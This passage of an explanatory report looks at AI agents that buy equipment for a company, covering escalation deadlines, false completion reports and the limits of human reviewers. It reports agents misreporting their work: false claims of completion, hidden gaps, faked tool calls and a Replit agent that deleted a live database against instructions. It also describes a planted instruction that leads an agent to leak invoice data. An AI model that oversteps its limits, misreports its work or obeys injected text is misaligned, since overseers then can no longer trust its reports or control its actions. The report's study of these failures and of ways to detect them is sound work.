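Cancelling the run avoids leaving it open indefinitely and frees the budget for other purchases. When Claude Code runs without a screen for asking the user, auto mode ends the process after too many blocks. Both waiting and cancelling follow what Tallam calls a fail-closed design, in which an action goes ahead only if every relevant control has explicitly allowed it, so a lack of response counts as a refusal.

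If the agent may proceed when a reviewer misses the deadline, the check catches fewer errors. A reviewer who answers 80% of requests in time and catches half of the errors in those catches only 40% of errors overall, which raises the probability of error that justifies asking about an $8,000 order from 1% to 1.25%. Dishonest suppliers could also exploit the deadline by sending a doubtful invoice on the Friday before a public holiday. Proceeding without an answer makes sense only when a wrong choice would cost very little, and then the agent might not have needed to ask.

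Passing the question to a deputy keeps the purchase moving while still having a person review it. The deputy must have authority to approve the amount and must not be the person who requested the equipment, or the company loses its segregation of duties. Deputies know less about the purchase, so the item has to include the original request, the quotes and the reason for stopping.

A company can combine these options and choose a different sequence for each kind of question:

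| Unanswered question | What should happen after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Which of two equally good offers should the agent take? | Proceed with either and record the choice |
| Which office should receive the machine? | Ask a colleague in the same department, then wait |
| May the agent order from a new supplier? | Ask a deputy in purchasing, then cancel |
| Are the supplier's new bank details genuine? | Ask a deputy in accounts, and hold the payment until someone confirms them |

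The deadline should depend on when an answer stops being useful. If a quote expires at 5 p.m. on Friday and a deputy needs half a working day to review it, the agent should send the deputy the request by noon on Friday. A standard three-day limit would miss that deadline if the question arose on Wednesday. In the meantime, the agent can continue with steps that don't depend on the answer, such as checking the other suppliers' documents.

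A reply can arrive after someone else has already decided, as when a reviewer returns from holiday and approves an order that a deputy refused the week before. The software should accept only the first decision, close the item for everyone else, and show the reviewer what the deputy decided. If the reviewer still wants to place the order, the agent should start again with a fresh quote.

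## The consolidated report and whether it is true

The consolidated report is the delegator's only source of information on ten of the twelve steps in the Monday purchase, and the agent that wrote it also carried out those steps. Employees report on their own work too, but a manager can usually ask somebody else who saw part of it, such as the clerk who matched the invoice. The equipment-buying agent also does the clerk's job, so if it skips the sanctions search at step 6 and reports having done it, no colleague can contradict the report.

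The agent's language model writes the report the same way it writes an email to a supplier, by producing text that fits the instructions, the results of its tool calls and its notes. Unless the company adds a check, nothing compares the report with the tool calls in the audit log.

### Four faults in a report

A report on the equipment purchase could mislead the delegator in four ways:

| Fault | What the agent writes | What happened |
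|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Chose the cheaper of two quotes" | A third quote arrived in a file the agent couldn't open |
| Claim that an undone step was done | "Checked the insurance certificate" | The agent never opened the certificate |
| Guess presented as a finding | "Delivery will take ten days" | The supplier gave no date, and the agent assumed the usual time |
| Compliance verdict without its grounds | "Supplier cleared" | The agent searched one sanctions list out of three |

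An omission is hard to spot because every sentence in the report may be true. A claim that the agent did a step it skipped is easier to disprove, since the record of tool calls contradicts it. A guess may be right, but the record neither contradicts nor supports it. The verdict "supplier cleared" may also be right, but neither the delegator nor an auditor a year later can tell what the agent checked.

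*MCAIR* (2026) formally defines a false completion report. Let *E* be 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't, and let *R* be 1 if the agent reported completing it and 0 if it didn't. The report is unfaithful when *R* is greater than *E*. If an agent fails and says so, its report is faithful because both values are 0.

This definition works for a whole task but can miss a skipped step. The right machine may arrive and the payment may go out on time, making *E* equal to 1, even though the agent never searched the sanctions lists. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* cites work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), who found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that a customer-service benchmark had counted as successes. A company that cares about its controls therefore has to compare *R* with *E* for each of the twelve steps.

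### From Replit's deleted database to GPT-6.1 Astra

False reports by agents drew wide attention in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, which lets customers program by describing what they want. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. By his account, the agent then told him that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and recovered data that he would have lost if he had believed the agent.

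Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating development databases from live ones. The separation limits what an agent can delete but doesn't make its reports more accurate.

Since then, developers have started testing for false reports. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards (published reports of safety tests) for its Claude 5 models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviour found in coding work. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a release partly because of misreporting.

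OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The model powers OpenAI's dots, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authority, and drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The overview doesn't give the number of flags, and they cover other misbehaviour as well as false reports.

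The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in ChatGPT and Codex in October, but OpenAI confirmed on Monday 28 September that it would not release the model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model fell short on staying within scope and authorization, and on "how it communicates back to the user" about its work.

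The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, gave more detail on the internal tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, and used external tools when that was unsafe. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that it did poorly on instruction-following tests and was not honest with testers about what it had and hadn't done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) says the inaccurate accounts appeared in some of the tests.

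News reports described this as more deceptive behaviour than in earlier models. "Deceptive" suggests an intention to mislead, but a model that had lost track of its actions could write the same false account. Jain's statement gave no failure rate, so it is hard to judge how far the model fell below OpenAI's standard.

Jain also described a trade-off, which ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes at greater length. OpenAI wants a model to stay within scope but also to avoid "laziness", where it gives up once a task "hits friction". GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessors. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that it had become better at completing complex tasks but less reliable at explaining what it had done.

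In purchasing, friction might be a supplier's website that rejects the agent's login at step 4. A lazy agent gives up on that supplier. A more persistent one emails the sales office, which is what the delegator would want. An agent that is too persistent looks for a colleague's password and logs in with it.

The trade-off explains the scope problem better than it explains the false reports. An agent can try every permitted way to get a quote, fail, and then report that it failed, so persistence and honesty don't obviously conflict. Jain mentioned both shortcomings but did not claim that the added persistence had caused the misreporting.

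According to Engadget, OpenAI planned to look for the root cause and to train the same base model further, rewarding the correct behaviour. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the replacement model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, nearly two months later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes it for complex professional work and reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep office tasks.

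*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". A company that switched its equipment-buying agent from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra might get better purchases but less complete reports. It should test the reports again whenever the model changes, for example by giving the agent ten purchases that each have a known obstacle and counting how many reports mention the obstacle.

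### How often agents claim work they did not do

Smyth and colleagues measured false reports directly. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent must review a set of files, such as the code of a billing service or a software team's list of pending work. They ran each task 20 times on each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The instructions did not pressure the agents to cheat and asked them to report how they had scoped the review.

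The researchers used tool-call records to determine which files each agent had read. They leniently counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. A separate model then compared each final report with the list of covered files. In the incomplete runs, agents falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of reports, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and acknowledged it in 19.6%.

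An agent's claim of completeness was almost worthless on this test. Agents covered every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 409, so even if every complete run ended with such a claim, only 47% of the claims were true.

Models also differed in how they misled the reader. When its review was incomplete, Grok-4.6 made a false claim only 9.8% of the time but left the gap unmentioned 65.9% of the time. Claude Opus 5 made a false claim 59.0% of the time and admitted the gap the rest of the time. A company that tested only for false statements would prefer Grok, although Grok's reports on incomplete reviews were misleading more often.

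Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew that some files still needed review.

Smyth and colleagues chose large sets of files with scattered evidence, partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce false claims. An ordinary equipment purchase involves far fewer documents, so its reports are probably more accurate. Developers have since replaced several of the tested models. But if the equipment buyer left a check undone in ten of the month's 200 purchases, and admitted gaps as rarely as the tested agents did, the delegator would hear about only two of the ten.

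Customer service is a closer comparison, because an agent there changes records in a company's database. Laksh Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* analysed 9,876 simulated conversations about airline bookings, retail orders and telephone service. A run failed if the final state of the system differed from the correct one. Advani used text patterns to sort the agents' closing messages into false claims of success, honest admissions and unclear cases. Human labels agreed with this sorting for 91.5% of a sample of 200.

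Agents falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of the failed airline and retail runs. Across all three areas, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model designed to reason at length before answering. In its reasoning, that model tended to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Most runs succeeded, so only about 6% of all runs ended in a false claim. At that rate, 12 of the company's 200 monthly reports would contain a false claim of success.

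| Task | How researchers established the truth | False or misleading reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a set of files | Record of tool calls | 80.4% of incomplete runs |
| Airline and retail service | Final state of the database | 45–48% of failed runs |
| Telephone service | Final state of the system | 3% of failed runs |
| Personal apps | Final state of the database | 75.8% of failed runs in which the agent recorded a result |

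The last row comes from older models, such as GPT-4o, and from the two agent designs that sometimes recorded a failure.

The figure for telephone service may be as low as 3% because the simulated customer could check the result independently, so a false claim might not have survived the next message. If so, purchasing could benefit too, since a supplier or a worker at the loading bay can contradict the agent. However, the evidence is only 15 false claims in one area of work, and Advani cautions that other differences between the tasks could explain the low figure. Even if the explanation is right, nobody outside the company can contradict a false claim about an internal budget check.

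Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis by Tang and colleagues (2026) of 20,574 coding sessions from everyday use, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of episodes of misbehaviour. This is a share of the misbehaviour, not of the sessions, so it doesn't show how often users received a false report.

### Why agents misreport

The best-supported explanation is that training rewards a convincing result. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. A grader who sees only the final report may prefer a confident account of half-finished work to an honest one. This does little harm on an easy task, because the model can do everything it claims. As tasks get harder or more tedious, doing the work takes more effort, but claiming to have done it does not.

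OpenAI has supported this explanation for o3, a model from 2025. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. But the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. Either the new training was too weak or it didn't carry over to tasks that were possible but tedious.

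Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training causes overclaiming. They also consider that the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did what it reported, so training never separated doing the work from claiming to have done it. In that case, better-informed graders would not be enough, and developers would also need training tasks that agents sometimes fail to finish.

A long run can also exceed the model's working memory, the amount of text it can take in at once. The software then typically replaces the earlier steps with a summary. By the end of a ten-day purchase, the search results from step 6 may have shrunk to "supplier checks done", and the agent can't tell from that which lists it searched. This explanation for false claims is plausible, but it can't account for the results on OverclaimBench, where all the files for a task fitted within every model's memory.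 Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material also claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it, which doesn't look like the result of forgetting a file or two.

Dividing the work between agents can add another source of error, because the agent that writes the report may repeat what the others told it without checking. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can do this. In a further experiment with 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them led agents to cover all the files more often, but when gaps remained, 83% to 100% of the reports, depending on the model, did not disclose the gaps. More capable models in the same family were no more honest about incomplete reviews.

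### Two reports on the same purchase

Suppose the supplier in the Monday purchase is an invented firm called Marlow Laser Ltd. The agent could report:

> Supplier cleared. Order placed, machine received, payment scheduled.

The delegator can only take "supplier cleared" on trust. A report with evidence would replace those two words with something like this:

| Sanctions check | Result |
|---|---|
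| Lists searched | US, UK and EU |
| Dates | 6 November, before the order; 12 November, before the payment |
| Name searched | Marlow Laser Ltd, with its company registration number |
| Closest match | Marlowe Lazer Trading, a firm in another country with a different number |
| Not checked | The firm's owners |
| Evidence | Link to the saved search results |

The delegator can now see that the agent found a similar name, why it dismissed the match, and that nobody checked the owners. The owners matter because US sanctions also cover a company that listed people own by half or more, even if the company isn't listed itself. With the shorter report, the delegator would have had no reason to ask.

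This version takes longer to read, which adds up over 200 purchases. The company could show only the "Not checked" line and any close matches at first, and keep the rest one click away.

A detailed report can also be false. An agent that never searched the lists could still write two dates and a record number, and the detail would make the claim more persuasive. The table is useful only if the search software supplies the dates and results and the link opens what that software saved.

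### Reports that software can check

The simplest remedy is to take facts about the purchase straight from the systems of record. The purchasing system shows whether an order exists, its amount, and whether someone recorded the delivery. The accounting system shows whether a payment is scheduled. Ordinary software can copy these facts to the top of the report, so the agent can't get them wrong.

Giving the agent a status field to fill in is not enough. In the personal-app tests that Advani analysed, two of the four agent designs always recorded "success" when they finished, whatever had happened, so the field looked more official than a sentence but contained no more information.

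Systems of record may show that the agent entered a supplier's name but not that it read the insurance certificate. For steps that these systems don't record, the agent should attach evidence to each claim, such as the page of the certificate with the expiry date. Software can confirm that the document exists and that the agent opened it before making the claim. It can't always tell whether the document supports the claim, so a person may still have to read the page. Several research groups have built tools that link an agent's claims to its actions, but these sources don't measure how much such links reduce false reports in an office.

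Omissions need a different remedy, because there is no claim to attach evidence to. The company can require every report to list skipped steps, but asking the agent to write the list is a weak safeguard. The agents on OverclaimBench were told to explain the scope of their review and still usually hid the gaps. The software should produce the list instead, by comparing the twelve required steps with the tool calls that succeeded. If no search of the sanctions lists succeeded, the software adds "step 6: no search recorded" to the report, whether or not the agent mentions it. The agent can add an explanation but can't delete the entry.

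Such a list works best for steps that leave a clear trace. It can show that the agent opened three quotes, but not whether it compared their warranties sensibly. It also needs a line for obstacles, such as a failed login or a file that wouldn't open, which the software can take from error messages. That would cover some of those that GPT-6.2 Astra tends to leave out.

A company could also have a separate model read the whole run and judge whether the report is true. Results so far are poor. Advani tested five models as judges, with several sets of instructions, on the customer-service conversations. The best judge found a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving it the full specification of the task did not help.

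The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of success. Among failed attempts, they rated those with honest admissions of failure as more likely to be failures than those with false claims of success, which is the reverse of what a company needs. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better, but a company should measure that before relying on one.

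Advani got better results with a much simpler program, trained on labelled examples to recognise words and word pairs that tend to appear in runs with false claims. It scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. When it could flag 10% of runs for a person to check, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, and half of its flags were correct.

If the equipment buyer's reports resembled these conversations, the program would flag 20 of them a month. Ten of those would contain false claims, and the program would miss about four other false reports. At $40 per review, the company would spend $800 to find the ten, or $80 each, which is cheap if even one of them conceals a lost $8,000 payment.

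The program would first need examples from purchasing, because its score fell to about 0.7 or below when it moved between airline and retail conversations. Advani found that 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind recovered most of the loss. At about 12 false reports a month, collecting that many would take the company at least four months, and somebody would have to find them all without the program's help. The program also responds to wording more than to facts. When Advani rewrote honest admissions in a confident style, the program's verdict changed in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

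A model may be more useful when it is asked a narrower question. Smyth and colleagues used software to list the files that the agent had and hadn't seen, so their judge only had to decide whether the report disclosed the gap, rather than work out from the full record what the agent had done. For a purchase, software could establish that the agent never opened the insurance certificate, and the model could check whether any sentence in the report implies that it did. The researchers used this method to measure agents, so a company would still have to test it as a safeguard on its own reports.

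*MCAIR* proposes detecting false reports from a model's internal activity instead of its words. This is mainly an option for developers, because a company that uses a model through ChatGPT or a similar service can't access that activity.

All of these comparisons depend on a record that the agent can't alter. When the evaluator METR examined about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, it found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96, according to Smyth and colleagues. The agents in those cases expected a scorer to read the transcripts. If an agent buying equipment could write to its own record, it could add an entry for a sanctions search that never took place, and its report would match the record.

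## The person who reads the inbox

An accurate report protects the company only if the reviewer notices what is wrong with the purchase. A study of 86 deployed agent systems, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), found that 74% rely mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. The cost rule for escalations used detection rates of 50% and 90% for the equipment buyer's reviewer. Recent experiments on people supervising agents have mostly found rates between 40% and 75%, even though faults were far more common in those experiments than in an office.

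### Why people miss faults in work they did not do

Psychologists were studying people who supervise machines decades before language models existed. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) examines what happens when a person has to take over from an automated system. Participants made decisions in a car navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends what to do. The study compared five levels of control, in which people decided everything themselves, received advice, let the program act once they agreed, let it act unless they objected, or left everything to it.

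When the program failed, people who had left everything to it took longer to reach a decision than people who had worked by hand. They had noticed the facts on the screen about as well but understood less of what they meant. Psychologists call this a loss of situation awareness, and it was smaller when people had kept some control. A reviewer who opens a purchase at step 7 is in a similar position. They can see that a quote is $900 lower but don't know that it leaves out delivery.

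Another problem is complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). In a central experiment from 1993, people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. They caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only about 33% when it stayed constant. The problem largely disappeared when watching the gauges was their only job. That is awkward for delegation, because people delegate so that they can do other work. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

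People also miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. After many images without a tool, they gave up each search sooner.

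Reading a purchase order is different from searching a picture, so these percentages may not carry over. But the equipment buyer's serious errors, at 0.77% of purchases, are about as rare as the rarest tools in the experiment. A more accurate agent may therefore lead its reviewer to miss a larger share of its errors, although fewer errors get through in total. In 1,000 bags, Wolfe's participants would have missed 16 of 100 tools if every tenth bag contained one, and three of 10 if every hundredth did.

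### Experiments with language-model agents

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an approval gate in purchasing. Eighty volunteers approved or denied requests from an agent that handled email, documents and procurement. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests would have broken the user's instructions.

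Many of these violations did not show in the approval request itself. In one example, a user asks the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

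The researchers gave four groups of 20 people different amounts of information:

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
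| The same facts, with a sentence on their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the facts around their combined effect seemed to help further, but with groups this small the difference could be due to chance. The arrangement didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these with either display, which is a concern for a twelve-step purchase.

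*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people without a software background, who are more like the typical delegator. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants whose approval was required for every action blocked 59.6% of these oversteps.

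In both experiments, people judged one action at a time. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people judging finished work. Its 36 participants each did six programming tasks with the help of a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the supplied checks but broke a requirement. In one task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

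The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They usually didn't suspect they had failed. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases people did some checking of their own, so laziness doesn't explain these results. Often they reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its code. Only 35 cases produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and in five of those the participant looked at the evidence without seeing what it meant. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found a related habit in some developers, who take passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Checking that an order matches the quote likewise won't show a purchasing clerk that the machine needs the wrong voltage.

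*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, people asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The agent's most common mistake was estimating the youth price when it couldn't find it. This happened to six people, three of whom noticed.

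In the second study, participants judged runs that had already finished, as an inbox reviewer does. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The third study tested an improved version of the list against the original display. People found errors faster with the improved list, but their overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% compared with 73%. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the improved list and 3.6 with the original display.

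| Experiment | How common the faults were | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Half of requests | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect | Half of requests | 76% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent defects in a third of tasks | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | Two thirds of answers | 39–65% |
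| Anthropic's test with paid coders | One dangerous command per session | 14% |

The tasks differ too much for a ranking, but across the experiments people let through a large share of faults, even in short sessions where faults are common. They also feel confident when they are wrong, so a company can't find the weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are. People caught the smallest share of faults in the test where faults were rarest, which fits Wolfe's finding, although that test differed from the others in many ways.

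An average detection rate may also overstate how often people catch the faults that matter most. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), users rated the failures they considered most severe as the hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions, not measurements, but a payment to a fraudster's account is probably harder to spot than a misspelled name because it looks like a normal payment.

### How supervision changes with experience

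These experiments lasted one session each, and people may supervise differently once they know an agent well. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of this, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, based on use of Claude Code. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 or more did so in over 40%.

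Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn runs from the user's message to the agent's next stop. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop reviewing each action and step in only when they need to, and CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community* reproduces this explanation.

The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints Anthropic's caution that some users may simply have been changing a setting they never liked, because Claude Code then asked about every action by default. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up.

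AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* highlights Anthropic's finding that, on the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it.

The study is somewhat reassuring for people who delegate, since experienced users approved less and intervened more. But the median turn lasted 45 seconds, and the longest ran for about 45 minutes. A programmer can watch a 45-second turn and interrupt it when something looks wrong, but nobody watches a purchase that takes ten days. We also can't tell from the interruption rate whether users stopped the turns that most needed stopping.

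### What a full queue does to a careful reviewer

The equipment buyer's 240 items a month are about 1.4 an hour, which leaves a reviewer plenty of time. But a company that is pleased with one agent will probably add others. Suppose one reviewer handles a shared inbox for several processes and takes an average of six minutes per item. The reviewer can then decide 10 items an hour. If 8 arrive each hour, the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and seems to have capacity to spare.

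The items don't arrive at even intervals, however, so some have to wait. The standard simple model of a queue assumes that items arrive at random, that review times vary randomly around their average (following an exponential distribution), and that one person takes the items in order. If λ is the average number of items arriving per hour and μ is the number the reviewer can decide per hour, the average time from an item's arrival to the decision is

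1/(μ − λ) hours.

At 8 items an hour, the average time to a decision is 1/(10 − 8) hours, or 30 minutes. At 9.5 items an hour, it is 1/(10 − 9.5), or two hours, so 19% more work makes the average time four times as long. One more process the size of the equipment buyer's would add almost that much work. At 10 items an hour, the formula no longer applies because the queue has no stable length and tends to keep growing.

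If every review took exactly six minutes, the average delays would be about 18 minutes and just over an hour, so the model's estimates are somewhat too high when review times are similar. They are too low when items arrive in clusters. For example, 30 runs may report the same error within a minute if the sanctions database goes down.

The formula also shows how much a reviewer gains by hurrying. When 9.5 items arrive an hour, spending 47 seconds less on each one cuts the average time to a decision from two hours to 30 minutes, while spending 15 seconds more raises it to ten hours. Colleagues waiting for their equipment will complain about a ten-hour delay long before anyone finds a missed fault.

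To see how this affects the detection rate, suppose a reviewer who spends six minutes on an item finds half of the faults, and each further minute has the same chance of revealing a fault that is still hidden. The table shows how long the reviewer can spend on each item while keeping the average time to a decision at 30 minutes.

| Items per hour | Minutes per item | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
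| 8 | 6.0 | 50% |
| 9.5 | 5.2 | 45% |
| 13 | 4.0 | 37% |
| 18 | 3.0 | 29% |
| 28 | 2.0 | 21% |

The first cut saves everybody 90 minutes and lowers the share of faults caught by five percentage points, so it seems harmless. But the inbox keeps filling, and each cut makes the next one seem normal. In the last row, the reviewer still decides every item within about half an hour on average but misses nearly four out of five faults.

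The detection rates in this table follow from an assumption, but there is some evidence that time matters. In the programming experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference must be time spent fixing the defect, so it overstates the value of looking longer.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is the best record of real reviewers over several months. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub, a site where developers share software. Between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. The median time to a review rose from 3.9 hours early on to 13.5 hours later. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers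 hadn't become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers with growing backlogs inspected the agents' code less closely, though they acknowledge that the agents may have improved. Either could explain the decline in comments, because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. A company would need to know how many faults the reviewers missed, which these records don't contain.

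*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem "oversight saturation", where agents produce work faster than people can examine it. It warns that this can go on for a long time before any failure gets through. Meanwhile, the inbox would look healthy, with every item decided and nobody waiting long.

### Fewer decisions or closer contact with the work

People who favour delegation argue that a reviewer checks a few well-prepared decisions more carefully than hundreds of prompts. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, its capacity, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent all 125 test actions, and 42% got through when the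 reviewer was sent only the riskiest 64%.

Turan says the result depends on the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has yet fitted to real reviewers. If reviewers do tire in roughly this way, extra questions can make a system less safe.

There is better evidence that constant prompts lead people to stop reviewing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt contained too little information, for instance by showing a short command that ran a long script. Claude Code's users approve nearly every prompt, which seems to be a similar reaction to being asked so often.

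Critics reply that someone who stops following the work gradually loses the knowledge needed to judge it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face and three co-authors, argues that the risks to people grow as they give agents more control. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to reviewers. It builds on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, which leaves the operator least prepared for the rare cases the machine can't handle.

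Mitchell and colleagues believe that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that the damage can spread to the agent. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Reviewers then have even less reason to look closely. This mechanism is plausible, but they present it as a possibility and don't test it.

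Yan's experiment is the most direct test of whether people review prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them. People who were asked about all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the seven excessive ones. A second group was asked about only the 10 actions that a screening model had picked out, including all seven excessive ones, and did no better, blocking 53.9% of the seven. A third group wrote standing rules first and then saw about 11 prompts each. They blocked only about 40%, mostly because they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

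Reducing the number of prompts therefore did not improve decisions in this test. But 18 prompts in little more than two minutes are unlikely to tire anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of the 2,400 approvals a month that the equipment buyer would otherwise need. The groups also weren't fully comparable, because Yan assigned all the later recruits to the group that wrote rules.

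The evidence is stronger for the other half of the supporters' claim, that decisions should be well prepared. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, better information cut wrong approvals from 55% to 24%, with the number of decisions unchanged. It also doubled the time per decision, which is practical only if a company asks about fewer actions. This gives an inbox an advantage over constant prompts if the company uses the saved time to prepare and read each item.

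Critics can point to evidence that watching an agent work helps. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched an agent use websites designed to manipulate customers, for example with hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised the agent, often because they stopped it as soon as it did something unexpected. But a split screen showed the agent's written plan and its actions separately, and several people missed actions while switching between the two.

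Knowledge of the work matters too. In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the results suggest that a company should choose reviewers who know purchasing over those who know the software. Mirsky and colleagues warn that escalation is ineffective when the person receiving it lacks the context, time or expertise to decide.

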